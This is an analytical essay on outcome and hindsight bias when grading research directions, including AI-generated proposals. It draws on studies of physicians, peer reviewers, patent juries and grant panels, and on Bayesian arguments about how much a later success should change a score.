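The evidence is mixed on whether seniority protects graders from outcome bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, surveyed 181 American doctors and medical students. Some questions described a friend who gives up a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin flip and either wins or loses. On these questions, students averaged 1.8 and attending physicians, who have finished their training, averaged 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no outcome bias) to 12 (the maximum). The medical questions showed a similar pattern, but the differences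 between ranks fell just short of statistical significance.

Among people of the same rank, older participants showed more bias, although the paper's conclusion states that bias decreased with age. The age data may be unreliable because an implausibly large number of students gave their age as 56 or over.

Liaw and colleagues suggest that doctors may learn over their careers to discount luck, or that senior doctors may be more confident and so less willing to revise a first judgement. If confidence is the reason, senior graders would also be slow to change their minds when a result justified it.

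Plaum and colleagues concluded that years of experience made no difference. But the analysis they describe tested whether experience changed the ratings overall, not whether outcomes swayed experienced physicians less. The supervisors in the study by van Sassen and colleagues had been practising for almost 20 years on average, so even long experience does not remove the bias.

### Research directions have no stated odds

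The bypass studies concern a single decision with a known risk and two possible outcomes. A research direction can turn out in many ways, and no one can look up its odds of working. Without stated odds, outcomes probably affect ratings more, because hindsight bias can add to their direct effect, though some of the increase may be a fair response to the evidence. Kneer and Skoczeń tested several ways to reduce the influence of outcomes on judgements of negligence. The most effective was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand, but graders of research have no such figure.

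It is uncertain how much hindsight bias would add to outcome bias. In one of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, a farmer skips flood protection and then either is or isn't flooded. Participants blamed the farmer more after a flood, almost entirely because it made them think the farmer had less reason to feel safe and should have seen the risk. Pezzo, Machacek and Marchal (2018) asked about the quality of a couple's decision to invest their life savings. The outcome had a large direct effect on participants' judgments, and their estimates of the investment's chances did not explain this effect. Asking graders whether a proposer should have known better may therefore invite more hindsight bias than asking how good the proposal was.

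Baron and Hershey tried making the odds less certain. In some cases they told students that one study had put the operation's death rate at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to prefer either. The outcome bias was not significantly different from when they gave a single rate of 8%. But that range is narrow compared with estimates for a research direction, where two experts might put the chances of success at 5% and 50%.

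Research proposals are also seldom as clear-cut as the headache case, as the low agreement among graders in Baig and colleagues' study suggests. Knowing the result can therefore sway the score more.

Research projects can end in many ways, which could weaken or strengthen outcome bias. Many end with a modest or ambiguous result, which should sway a grader less than a patient's death in surgery. But the grader can choose which result to count. The attention-only proposal of 2016 was for a better translation model, and a grader in 2026 might give it credit for chatbots, which were not part of it.

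## When later success is fair evidence of a good idea

A grader can be right to raise a score after a success. Baron and Hershey could treat any effect of the outcome as bias because they had told participants the odds. Graders of research directions don't know the odds, and a result may help them estimate how good a direction was at the start. But it is hard to know how much a result should change a score.

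### The argument for ignoring outcomes

The argument for ignoring outcomes altogether is that a direction's quality at proposal time, by definition, depends only on what people could know then, which doesn't include the outcome. The grader can examine the same information the proposer had and judge how promising it made the direction. On this argument, the outcome adds nothing, and using it can only make the score less accurate.

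Baron and Hershey note that only a clairvoyant could use the outcome of a decision to improve that decision. The outcome is therefore not part of a proposal's quality, but it can still be evidence of that quality. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, compares learning the outcome to hearing that a horse has won a race, which is a good reason to think that the horse is fast.

The grader may not have all of the proposer's information. A researcher may have run a small trial that the proposal never mentions, or may have a sense of which methods tend to fail. A language model may have drawn on papers that the grader has not read. If the direction then succeeds, the grader has some reason to think that this unseen information was favourable. Hershey and Baron (1992) made this point about decisions in general in *Judgment by outcomes*. In a sentence that Sanchirico quotes, they call the outcome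 "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality" when the decision-maker has, or should have, more information than the judge.

A reply, *Judgment by Outcomes: Why Is It Interesting?* (1995), accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. This is the fallacy of reasoning that, because rain makes the street wet, a wet street means it must have rained. Similarly, bad decisions tend to end badly, but it doesn't follow that a decision that ended badly was probably bad.

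That is correct, but it does not refute Hershey and Baron's claim. Suppose only one direction in ten is strong, and strong directions succeed four times as often as weak ones. A success then raises the chance that a direction was strong from 10% to about 31%. Success is therefore an imperfect indicator of a strong direction, even though the direction was still probably weak. The reply also argued that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether they are wrong to do so.

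### How far a result should move a grader

Suppose a direction is either strong, with a 40% chance of success, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before hearing the result, the grader thinks the two are equally likely. Out of 100 strong directions and 100 weak ones, 40 strong and 10 weak will succeed on average. Strong directions therefore make up 40 of the 50 successes, or 80%, and 60 of the 150 failures, or 40%. A success should raise the grader's estimate that the direction was strong from 50% to 80%, and a failure should lower it to 40%.

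Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting estimate. The grader multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the direction was strong divided by its probability if the direction was weak:

- After a success: 1/1 × 0.40/0.10 = 4/1, or 80%.
- After a failure: 1/1 × 0.60/0.90 = 2/3, or 40%.

In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) uses this ratio to decide when an outcome is relevant to judging an earlier choice. If the ratio is 1, the outcome is no evidence either way. The further it is from 1, the more the outcome should count.

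A grader who moves to 95% after a success has overreacted by 15 percentage points, and one who drops to 15% after a failure has overreacted by 25. Bias is this excess. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, define it in much the same way, as giving the outcome undue weight compared with other information about the decision. A grader can also react too little. One who stays at 50% after a success is 30 points too low.

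Failure moves the estimate less than success does because failure is common for strong and weak directions alike. The grader's average estimate should also be the same before and after the results. A quarter of all the directions succeed, so the average afterward is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, the same as the starting estimate. The overreacting grader averages 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 15% = 35%, and so would think worse of a typical batch of proposals merely because someone had tested them. A laboratory could look for this error without knowing the true quality of any proposal, by checking whether its graders' average estimate falls after a whole batch has been tested.

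The correct size of the update depends on the assumed chances of success, as the table shows for a grader who starts at 50%.

| Chance of success if strong / if weak | Correct estimate after success | Correct estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 20% | 67% | 43% |
| 40% / 10% | 80% | 40% |
| 40% / 2% | 95% | 38% |

If weak directions almost never work, the grader who moved to 95% was right to do so. Fischhoff and Beyth argued in 1974 that researchers can tell a justified change from an unjustified one only when they have a well-defined model of how the outcomes arise, and that such models are rare outside the laboratory. A grader of research directions can still write down a guess at the percentages, so that others can check whether the change in the score follows from it.

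### What a result reveals about the proposer

A success is weaker evidence about what the proposer knew than about the direction itself. Sanchirico shows this with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and the other holds the reverse. A coin flip decides which urn to use. One group privately sees a ball drawn from it, and the experimenter puts the ball back. A second group then sees a red ball drawn from the same urn.

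The second group should think it 75% likely that the urn is the mostly red one. The chance that the first group also saw a red ball is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, up from 50%. So the public draw raises the probability that the urn is mostly red by 25 points, but the probability that the first group saw a red ball by only 12.5 points. Similarly, a grader who learns that a direction worked should become more confident that the method is good, but only somewhat more confident that the proposer had good reasons to expect it to work.

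Sanchirico sets two conditions for treating later success as evidence of a good idea. The proposer must have been in a position to know something relevant, and must now be unable or unwilling to reveal all of it. Whether the second condition holds will vary between AI systems. If a laboratory keeps a full log of the papers a model read and the trials it ran, graders can look at these directly, and the outcome provides less additional evidence.

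Some of what looks like outcome bias in experiments may be an inference of this kind. Sanchirico suggests that participants in the bypass study could have imagined the physician knew more about the patient than the text stated. The replication by Aiyer and colleagues fits this suggestion, because the outcome changed ratings more when the physician made the decision than when the patient did. But people may also hold physicians more responsible for deaths, and the effect was large in both cases.

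### When the correct change is zero

Suppose quality means how promising a direction was given a fixed body of information. If the grader has all of that information, the outcome should not change the score. For example, a grader who knows that a bet had a 20% chance of paying back ten times its cost learns nothing more about the bet's quality from the result. Baron and Hershey make the same point about drawing cards with replacement from a standard deck, which teaches people nothing about the deck's mix of colours because they already know it.

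In an experiment reported in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), luck influenced participants' judgements of other people even though participants could observe those people's effort perfectly. Having independent third parties make the judgements did not solve the problem.

Full sharing is a demanding condition, however. Hedden's *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* argues that an outcome can be informative even to someone who has all the original evidence, because that person may be unsure what the evidence supports. In one example, an analyst has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst then learns that an exposed person did get the cancer, which is a good reason to think that the first version was right and so that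 the data had pointed to cancer all along.

Graders of research are often in the analyst's position. Someone could read every relevant paper from before 2017 and still not know how to weigh the speed of attention against the difficulty of representing word order. The transformer's success is some evidence that a careful reader would have given more weight to speed. Hedden accepts that a perfect reasoner might have no such doubts, but graders are not perfect reasoners. Learning the outcome should therefore leave a grader's judgment of the direction unchanged only when the grader knows both what the evidence was and how strongly it supported the direction, as in a gamble with stated odds.

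Hedden's argument assumes that evidence usually points towards the truth. This is reasonable in general but less safe for famous discoveries, since people often remember a discovery because the evidence at the time pointed the other way. A grader who looks back only at celebrated surprises has picked the cases where success is the poorest guide to what the earlier evidence supported. Hedden also concedes that people can revise their judgements more than the evidence warrants, so the argument justifies some revision in hindsight, but not necessarily as much as a grader makes.

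### Picking winners from a large batch

The calculations so far assume that the grader would have heard about the direction whether or not it worked, but often the grader hears about it because it worked.

Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, each with a 10% chance of success. About ten will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. The AI's developer can therefore count on having a success to show, even though every proposal was weak. A developer whose AI made 100 strong proposals could count on the same. The likelihood ratio for a single chosen success is therefore almost exactly 1, and a grader should learn almost nothing from it about the AI's judgement.

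Ten successes are no better as evidence if the developer leaves out the failures. Suppose an AI's proposals are either all strong or all weak, and each one succeeds or fails independently, with the same chances of success as before (40% if strong, 10% if weak). The table compares two AIs that each had ten successes.

| Proposals tested | Successes | Failures | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
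| 25 | 10 | 15 | Strong, by about 2,400 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | Weak, by almost 7 billion to 1 |

The figures come from multiplying the likelihood ratios. Each success multiplies the odds by 4 and each failure by 2/3, so the first record gives 4¹⁰ × (2/3)¹⁵ and the second gives 4¹⁰ × (2/3)⁹⁰. Real proposals differ in quality, and related ones tend to succeed or fail together, so real records would support less extreme odds. But the direction of the evidence would still depend on the number of failures.

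This matters more for AI than for people because AI proposals are cheap. At the costs Yu and colleagues report, 100 ideas come to less than $20. A human researcher could hardly write and abandon that many proposals without anyone noticing.

A developer who reports a success should therefore report how many proposals the AI made, how many anyone tested, how people chose those, and how many of them failed. Untested proposals count toward the total but not as failures. A record of how the AI ranked its proposals beforehand also helps. If all ten successes were among its top 20 choices, where chance would have put about two, the AI could tell its better ideas from its worse ones.

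Outcomes can be strong evidence when every attempt is counted. Wittlin distinguishes a single outcome, which can never settle the matter, from a large and representative sample, which can rule out chance. The AI with ten successes in 25 attempts has such a sample, if nobody chose those 25 after seeing the results.

### Luck, and success that breeds success

A direction can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, measured how people reward luck in professional football. They compared shots that hit the goalpost and went in with shots from similar positions that hit the post and stayed out. Whether such a shot goes in is close to random, and the University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports that the two groups of players did not differ significantly in average performance.

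Players whose shots went in still got more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The effect was larger when the goal was critical to the result and when the player was up and coming rather than established. If newcomers to research benefit in the same way, one lucky result could raise graders' opinion of an AI system most when the system has no track record.

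The extra playing time also gives a lucky player more chances to score. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, where early success attracts the attention and resources that produce later success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see what others had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", each showing its own download counts.

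Different songs won in different worlds. "Lockdown" ranked 26th with visitors who saw no download counts, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Displaying the counts also widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. A grader looking back at research has seen only one course of events, and can't check whether a celebrated direction would have succeeded in others.

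Chance can affect citations too. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli, Gaulé and Gruber studied a weekly email that announces new economics papers in an effectively random order. The papers at the top of the list were about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations. Citation counts therefore partly measure a paper's visibility, which is a problem for any score that uses citations as the outcome.

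Luck reduces how much a success should change a score. In the earlier example, the strong direction had a 40% chance of success and the weak one 10%. If half of all directions are instead decided by a lottery with a 25% chance of success, regardless of quality, those chances become 32.5% and 17.5%. A success should then raise a grader's estimate that a direction is strong from 50% to 65%, and a failure should lower it to 45%. A grader who ignores the lottery would move to 80% after a success, which is 15 points too high.

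How much luck to allow for depends on what counts as success. Whether a translation model beats its rivals on a fixed test depends mostly on the model and how well the team built it. Who noticed the design, and when, matters much more if success means that hundreds of other researchers adopted it.

### Three grading policies

Graders could ignore outcomes, use nothing else, or change their scores by a stated amount. Each policy suits a different task.

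Ignoring outcomes is right when graders are judging how promising a direction looked on a fixed record, and they have that record and know how to weigh it. It can also be sensible when outcomes are informative but graders can't be trusted not to give them too much weight. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes the same dispute in law, where opponents of using outcomes to prove fault cite hindsight bias and supporters reply that people who learn the outcome are updating their beliefs properly.

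In the 40% and 10% example, a grader who ignores the result is 30 points off after a success and 10 points off after a failure, for an average error of 15 points. The grader who moves to 95% after a success or 15% after a failure has an average error of 22.5 points. Ignoring the evidence would be better than overreacting that much, though a grader who overreacted by only a few points would do better than either. Sanchirico warns anyone trying to remove the bias that if people would otherwise react too little to an outcome, the bias may supply part of the adjustment they should make.

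Judging by outcomes alone is right when the question is whether a method works, because the quality of the original proposal doesn't matter then. It can also be a fair way to compare proposers when each has a long, complete record on similar problems and graders can see little of their reasoning. Baron and Hershey say that judging by outcomes is most useful when there is little other information.

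The policy has a drawback if proposers know about it. Loewenfeld models people who choose on behalf of others and are rewarded or punished based on random outcomes, and predicts that this can push them towards whichever option is most likely to come out ahead, even when another option is better. Suppose one gamble pays the number of dollars shown on a die. Another pays 50 cents less, except that a roll of 1 pays $6.50. The second gamble is worth $4.00 on average and the first only $3.50, but the first pays more on five rolls out of six. A laboratory that rewarded an AI for each success, whatever its size, could similarly teach it to propose safe, minor projects instead of good bets that usually fail.

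Changing the score by a stated amount is right when the grader can see only part of what made a proposal promising, as is usual in research. The grader first records an estimate made without knowing the result, then states how likely that result would have been for a strong direction and for a weak one, and calculates a new estimate from these figures. If the figures are uncertain, the grader can give a range. For a direction that started at 50% and succeeded, the range might run from 65%, if luck decided half of all outcomes, to 80%, if luck decided none. To justify 95%, the grader would have to explain why weak directions almost never succeed.

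## Reviewers and courts that know the result

Journal reviewers usually see a study's results along with its methods, and judges in patent cases know the invention before they decide whether it was obvious. Someone grading an old research direction is in much the same position. Reviewers know their field, and courts have rules meant to keep hindsight out, so evidence about them helps show whether expertise or rules protect a grader from hindsight bias.

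### One set of methods, five versions of the results

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney asked 75 reviewers from a behaviourist psychology journal to assess a short manuscript about an invented experiment on whether rewarding young children for doing puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism thought it did, and behaviourists mostly denied it.

Every copy had the same introduction and methods. In one version the results supported the behaviourists, and in another Mahoney swapped two of the curves so that they supported the critics. Two versions had ambiguous results, and their discussions favoured opposite sides. The last version left out the results, and Mahoney told its reviewers that the editor would evaluate the results separately. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, by the 67 reviewers who replied.

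| | Results fit the reviewers' view | Results contradict it | No results | Mixed results, favourable / critical discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 / 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 / 1.7 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 / 1.4 |
| Share who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% | 54% / 29% |

All the groups rated the topic about equally relevant, with averages between 4.9 and 5.3. They differed over how well the experiment had addressed it, although the procedures were the same.

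The last row of the table concerns a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section described eight children in groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read agreeable results pointed out the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who read disagreeable ones.

A reviewer with good reason to believe a theory also has some reason to suspect the methods of a study that contradicts it, and to check that study more closely. But a reviewer who closely checks only contradicting studies will find faults mostly in those, and may come to believe that the supporting studies were better designed.

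The groups were small, and methods ratings differed significantly in the statistical sense between the first two groups but not across all five. The experiment also tested how reviewers respond to results they agree with, rather than to studies that succeed, since the unwelcome version reported a clear effect in the direction the reviewers did not expect. The nearest equivalent for AI proposals would be a grader who has spent years on recurrent networks and looks harder for flaws in the attention-only model than a colleague would.

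Reviewers also overestimated how much others would agree with their judgements. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they predicted 0.69 for the methods ratings and 0.72 for the recommendation, but actual agreement was 0.03 and 0.30. A grader who is sure that any competent researcher would have rated an old proposal the same way may be making a similar mistake.

### A taste for good news, or a distorted view of the methods

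Preferring positive results is not necessarily a misjudgement. An editor may reasonably think that readers have more use for a treatment that works than for one that makes no difference. Reviewers who only had this preference would recommend positive studies more often, but they would still give identical methods the same marks.

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested this by sending a fabricated medical trial to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, 210 of whom returned a review (summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*). The trial compared a single dose of antibiotics before surgery with the same dose followed by another 24 hours of treatment. In one version, one treatment did better, and in the other version, there was no difference between them. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, doctors disagreed about which treatment to use, so either result would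 have been useful to them.

Reviewers recommended publication for 97.3% of the positive manuscripts and 80.0% of the no-difference manuscripts. They scored the methods at 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version, although the methods text was the same. Emerson's team had planted five errors in each version. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version, so both groups missed more than four out of five on average.

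A preference for positive results could explain the recommendations, but not the methods scores or the errors. Some reviewers may have based every rating on their overall opinion of the paper. In Mahoney's study, methods ratings and recommendations correlated at 0.94 among reviewers who read clear results. Other reviewers may have noticed errors but not reported them because they wanted to accept the paper. Either habit would still mislead anyone who used the form to judge the methods.

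The effect was larger at one journal, where Science News reports that 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues found a clearer misperception among economists. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2023), about 500 researchers read descriptions of four hypothetical studies, each reporting either a large, significant effect or a null result (no clear effect). The researchers thought the null results were less important, which can be a matter of taste, and of lower quality. They also thought the null results were less precisely estimated, which was a factual error because the sample size and the precision of the estimates were the same either way.

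About one in eight participants was an associate editor of a journal, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023), and the penalty was about as large among editors as among PhD students. The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect, even though a null result is most informative when people expected something else. It was smaller when the descriptions gave standard errors instead of p-values, so how a form presents a result may matter.

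A laboratory that favors successful AI proposals when deciding what to expand is only using what it has learned. But if success also raises the score for the experiment plan, the laboratory will misjudge how well its AI plans experiments. Mahoney suggested reviewing methods before the results are available, as did Chopra's team.

### Smaller effects at a conference and a journal

*Metascience on Peer Review*, a field experiment by Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), found a weaker preference for positive results. The three were organising a psychology conference and added an invented 300-word abstract to the real submissions. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that 127 reviewers saw it with either a significant or a non-significant result. They scored the significant version about 1 point higher out of 10 (p = 0.039). Whether the abstract described an original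 study or a replication made no difference.

Elson and colleagues called the bias small and thought it unlikely to have affected acceptance rates much. If the test was two-sided and the groups were about equal in size, that p-value implies a d of roughly 0.37, which is between small and medium. The setting could have made the effect larger or smaller. Reviewers read only 300 words, so they may have relied on the result because they had little else to go on. But this conference's organisers were unusually concerned about publication bias, and its reviewers may have been too. Because the score was an overall recommendation, it can't distinguish a preference for positive results from a distorted view of the methods.

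*Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002) examined real decisions on 745 manuscripts reporting controlled studies that the medical journal JAMA received between 1996 and 1999. JAMA published 78 of the 383 with positive results (20.4%) and 51 of the 341 with negative results (15.0%). After adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. The data are therefore consistent with both no bias and nearly doubled odds.

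Even the top of that range is far below what the antibiotics experiment found. Its reviewers' odds of recommending publication were about 36 to 1 for the positive version and 4 to 1 for the other, a ratio of 9. Part of the gap may exist because one reviewer's recommendation differs from the decision of a journal that rejects more than 80% of submissions. Authors also tend not to submit negative results. If they submit only their best negative studies, a fair journal should accept negative manuscripts more often than positive ones, so similar acceptance rates could hide a bias. The adjustment for quality would correct for this only to the extent that its measures captured the difference in quality.

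There is therefore stronger evidence that a study's result affects how experts judge its methods, even when the methods are identical, than that it affects what journals publish. The effect on experts' judgment matters more for grading AI proposals, because graders' scores are often the final product, with no editor to weigh them against other opinions.

### Inventions that look obvious afterwards

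A reviewer learns a study's result shortly after it happens, but a grader looking back at the attention-only model has also had years to get used to the idea. Patent law deals with that problem directly. To qualify for a U.S. patent, an invention must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the filing date. Courts often decide this long after that date (Karshtedt, 2021, *Nonobviousness*).

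Rating the originality of an old proposal means answering almost the same question. The filing date corresponds to the cutoff date, the "prior art" (what was already known) to the earlier literature, and the person of ordinary skill to a competent researcher of the time. Many inventions also combine parts that already existed, as the attention-only model did.

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how knowing an invention affects judgments of whether it was obvious. Mock jurors read about a technical field, its prior art and a problem someone was trying to solve. Only some of them read one more sentence, which revealed the invention. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and the solution was a ball with finger positions marked on it. The other was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to mix salt into the plastic.

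Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* combines the baseball results with those of an identical later study. It reports that 34% of jurors who had not seen the baseball solution called it obvious, compared with 71% of those who had. For the lure, the shares were 23% and 54%. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) reports that jurors who knew the invention and called it obvious were also more confident than those who judged without knowing it. A grader's confidence that an idea was obvious is therefore poor evidence that it was.

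American courts have tried several ways to prevent this:

- Judges can warn jurors about hindsight and tell them to avoid it.
- The Graham framework, from a 1966 Supreme Court case, has decision-makers first establish the prior art, how the invention differs from it, and the ordinary level of skill.
- The suggestion test requires some earlier teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the known parts.

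None of these significantly reduced the bias in Mandel's experiments. Courts had designed the suggestion test largely to combat hindsight, as the Harvard Law Review's *KSR v teleflex* (2007) explains, but the Supreme Court rejected rigid use of it in *KSR v. Teleflex*, a 2007 case about car pedals. Before the ruling, Mandel had argued in *Patently Non-Obvious II* for keeping the test because it did not seem to cause wrong decisions and might help with complex technology. Mandel mainly proposed having people judge obviousness before they learn what the invention is.

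The study also varied whether the prior art contained an explicit hint, and *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) reports the results. The hint raised the share of jurors who expected an obvious solution from 42% to 49% among those who did not know the invention, and from 71% to 85% among those who did. The second increase may be larger by chance, or because hints stand out more once people know where they lead. A grader who finds a sentence from 2016 questioning the need for recurrence could overrate it for the same reason.

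Courts sometimes judge with hindsight while warning against it. The 1966 case concerned a plough whose parts were arranged so that the shank could flex along its whole length. At first nobody fully understood why it worked better, and the lawyer for the inventor, Graham, proposed the flexing explanation only during the lawsuit. The Supreme Court reasoned that a skilled person who knew the value of this flexing "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did". Later in the opinion, it warned against using hindsight.

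Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, use this case to argue that patent law treats hindsight inconsistently. They don't conclude that the law should do more to exclude hindsight.

### Could the jurors who knew the answer be right?

Lunney and Johnson object first to Mandel's wording. Jurors who had not seen the invention had to say whether any solution was obvious, so they also had to guess whether one existed, while jurors who had seen it only had to judge the solution they were shown. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap between the groups.

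Lunney and Johnson also argue that the gap doesn't establish which group was closer to the truth. People who know little about a field may find its problems harder than a skilled person would, and seeing the answer could correct for this. In the actual lawsuits over the baseball and the lure, the judges split two to two. Lunney and Johnson accept that these decisions are an imperfect standard, because the judges applied rules that already reflected a fear of hindsight.

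Their own experiment concerned a cheap toothbrush that would clean both between and behind the teeth. Of the students who had not seen a design, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had seen one. A third group saw four designs and learned that one had succeeded, but not which one. Only 38% of this group called the successful design obvious. The share was 58% in a fourth group, which saw the same four designs after trying to solve the problem themselves.

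Lunney and Johnson reason that working on the problem made the fourth group think more like skilled designers, though a few minutes of thinking about toothbrushes is a weak substitute for training. They suggest that seeing the answer may bring untrained people closer to an expert's view, because the group's 58% was not significantly different from 70%. But if the first group had about 50 people, as the third and fourth did, 58% is not significantly different from 48% either, so the result fits judgement without hindsight just as well.

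The order of the designs may have mattered too. In the third group, 90% called the first design on the list obvious, and 6% said the same of the last. People who know that one of several ideas succeeded may look for a winner and settle on the first plausible one. Anyone who gives graders a list of old proposals should therefore vary the order.

Lunney and Johnson's argument is stronger for jurors than for expert graders. A specialist in machine translation can understand the papers of 2016 without seeing the transformer, so they have less need for the answer as a guide. But they also know much more about what came later. Mandel's later study of patent decisions found only tentative evidence that technical training slightly reduces hindsight bias.

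### Rating the originality of an old proposal

Lunney and Johnson accept that hindsight can make connecting earlier references seem easy, because only the ones that turned out to be useful remain in view. An American judge, Giles Rich, pictured an inventor in a shop with all the prior art hanging on the walls. Hindsight takes the other references off the walls. Someone who looks back at 2016 has a similarly selective view if they remember the first attention paper and the slowness of recurrent networks, but few of the other ideas then competing for researchers' time.

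Graders may also misjudge how much their predecessors could see. Mandel describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but listeners recognised 3%.

Patent law distinguishes an idea that was obvious to try from one that people could reasonably expect to work. Before 2007, the main patent appeals court generally required both for an invention to count as obvious. The Supreme Court then held that being obvious to try can be enough when there are only a few identified, predictable solutions. In 2016, removing recurrence may have been an obvious thing to try for anyone frustrated by its slowness, but it was much less clear that translation would still work without it. If the only question on a form is whether a proposal was "obvious",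 graders' answers combine the two judgments, and knowing the result more directly affects their judgment of whether the idea could be expected to work.

Courts also allow some hindsight in the inventor's favour. They can count commercial success as evidence that an invention was not obvious, reasoning that if such a valuable idea had been easy, somebody else would have had it first. But patent owners seldom go to court over failed products, so success does little to distinguish non-obvious inventions from obvious ones in these cases. Similarly, we learn little about an AI from one success picked from a large batch of its proposals.

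The parallel with patents is imperfect. Mandel's first group never saw the invention, whereas anyone grading a proposal has to read it, even before its results exist. Because a clear statement of an idea makes it look easy, some of the effect Mandel found could influence a grader in 2016 as easily as one in 2026. Hiding the outcome would not remove that part. The experiments also measured only the effect of revealing a solution, not the further effect of its having been the standard design for ten years.

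### How much reviewers can foresee

A grader who insists that the right choice was clear in 2016 is also claiming that experts could have foreseen it. Peer review provides some evidence of how much experts can foresee, because reviewers score work before anyone knows its long-term influence.

In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the conference, revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees reached the same decision on 123 of 166 papers, which gives a kappa of 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

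Cortes and Lawrence then compared review scores with the citations each paper had gathered over seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at telling good ones from great ones. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

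Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether a paper might have a major impact, predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

Results from later conferences are similar. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports that scores correlated with citation rates at 0.12 to 0.19 for accepted papers at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, and at about 0.09 to 0.10 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that ICLR review scores had essentially no power to predict how far a paper redirected later work. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted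 ones to be among the most disruptive 10%.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) found a much higher correlation, 0.49, between human scores and later citations. But its sample was the 1,000 most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Because the papers were chosen by their outcomes, the correlation doesn't measure how well reviewers would pick future successes out of all submissions.

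These correlations are low partly because of the measures used. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, so the scores vary less, and citations depend on luck and a topic's popularity as well as on quality. Reviewers may have judged rigour correctly even though their scores predicted citations poorly.

Grant panels are closer to graders of AI proposals, because they judge research before anyone has carried it out. Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Among researchers with similar records, experience and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue". The panels apparently learned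 something from the proposals that the applicants' reputations did not already show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant had above-median citations and another had below-median, the more cited one would have the better panel score about 54% of the time. Even among the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

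The two analyses are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44, but the standard deviation was 574. Scores can track average citations over many thousands of grants and still barely help predict which of two good proposals will do better. Neither analysis included proposals that the NIH turned down, so neither measures how well panels reject poor ones.

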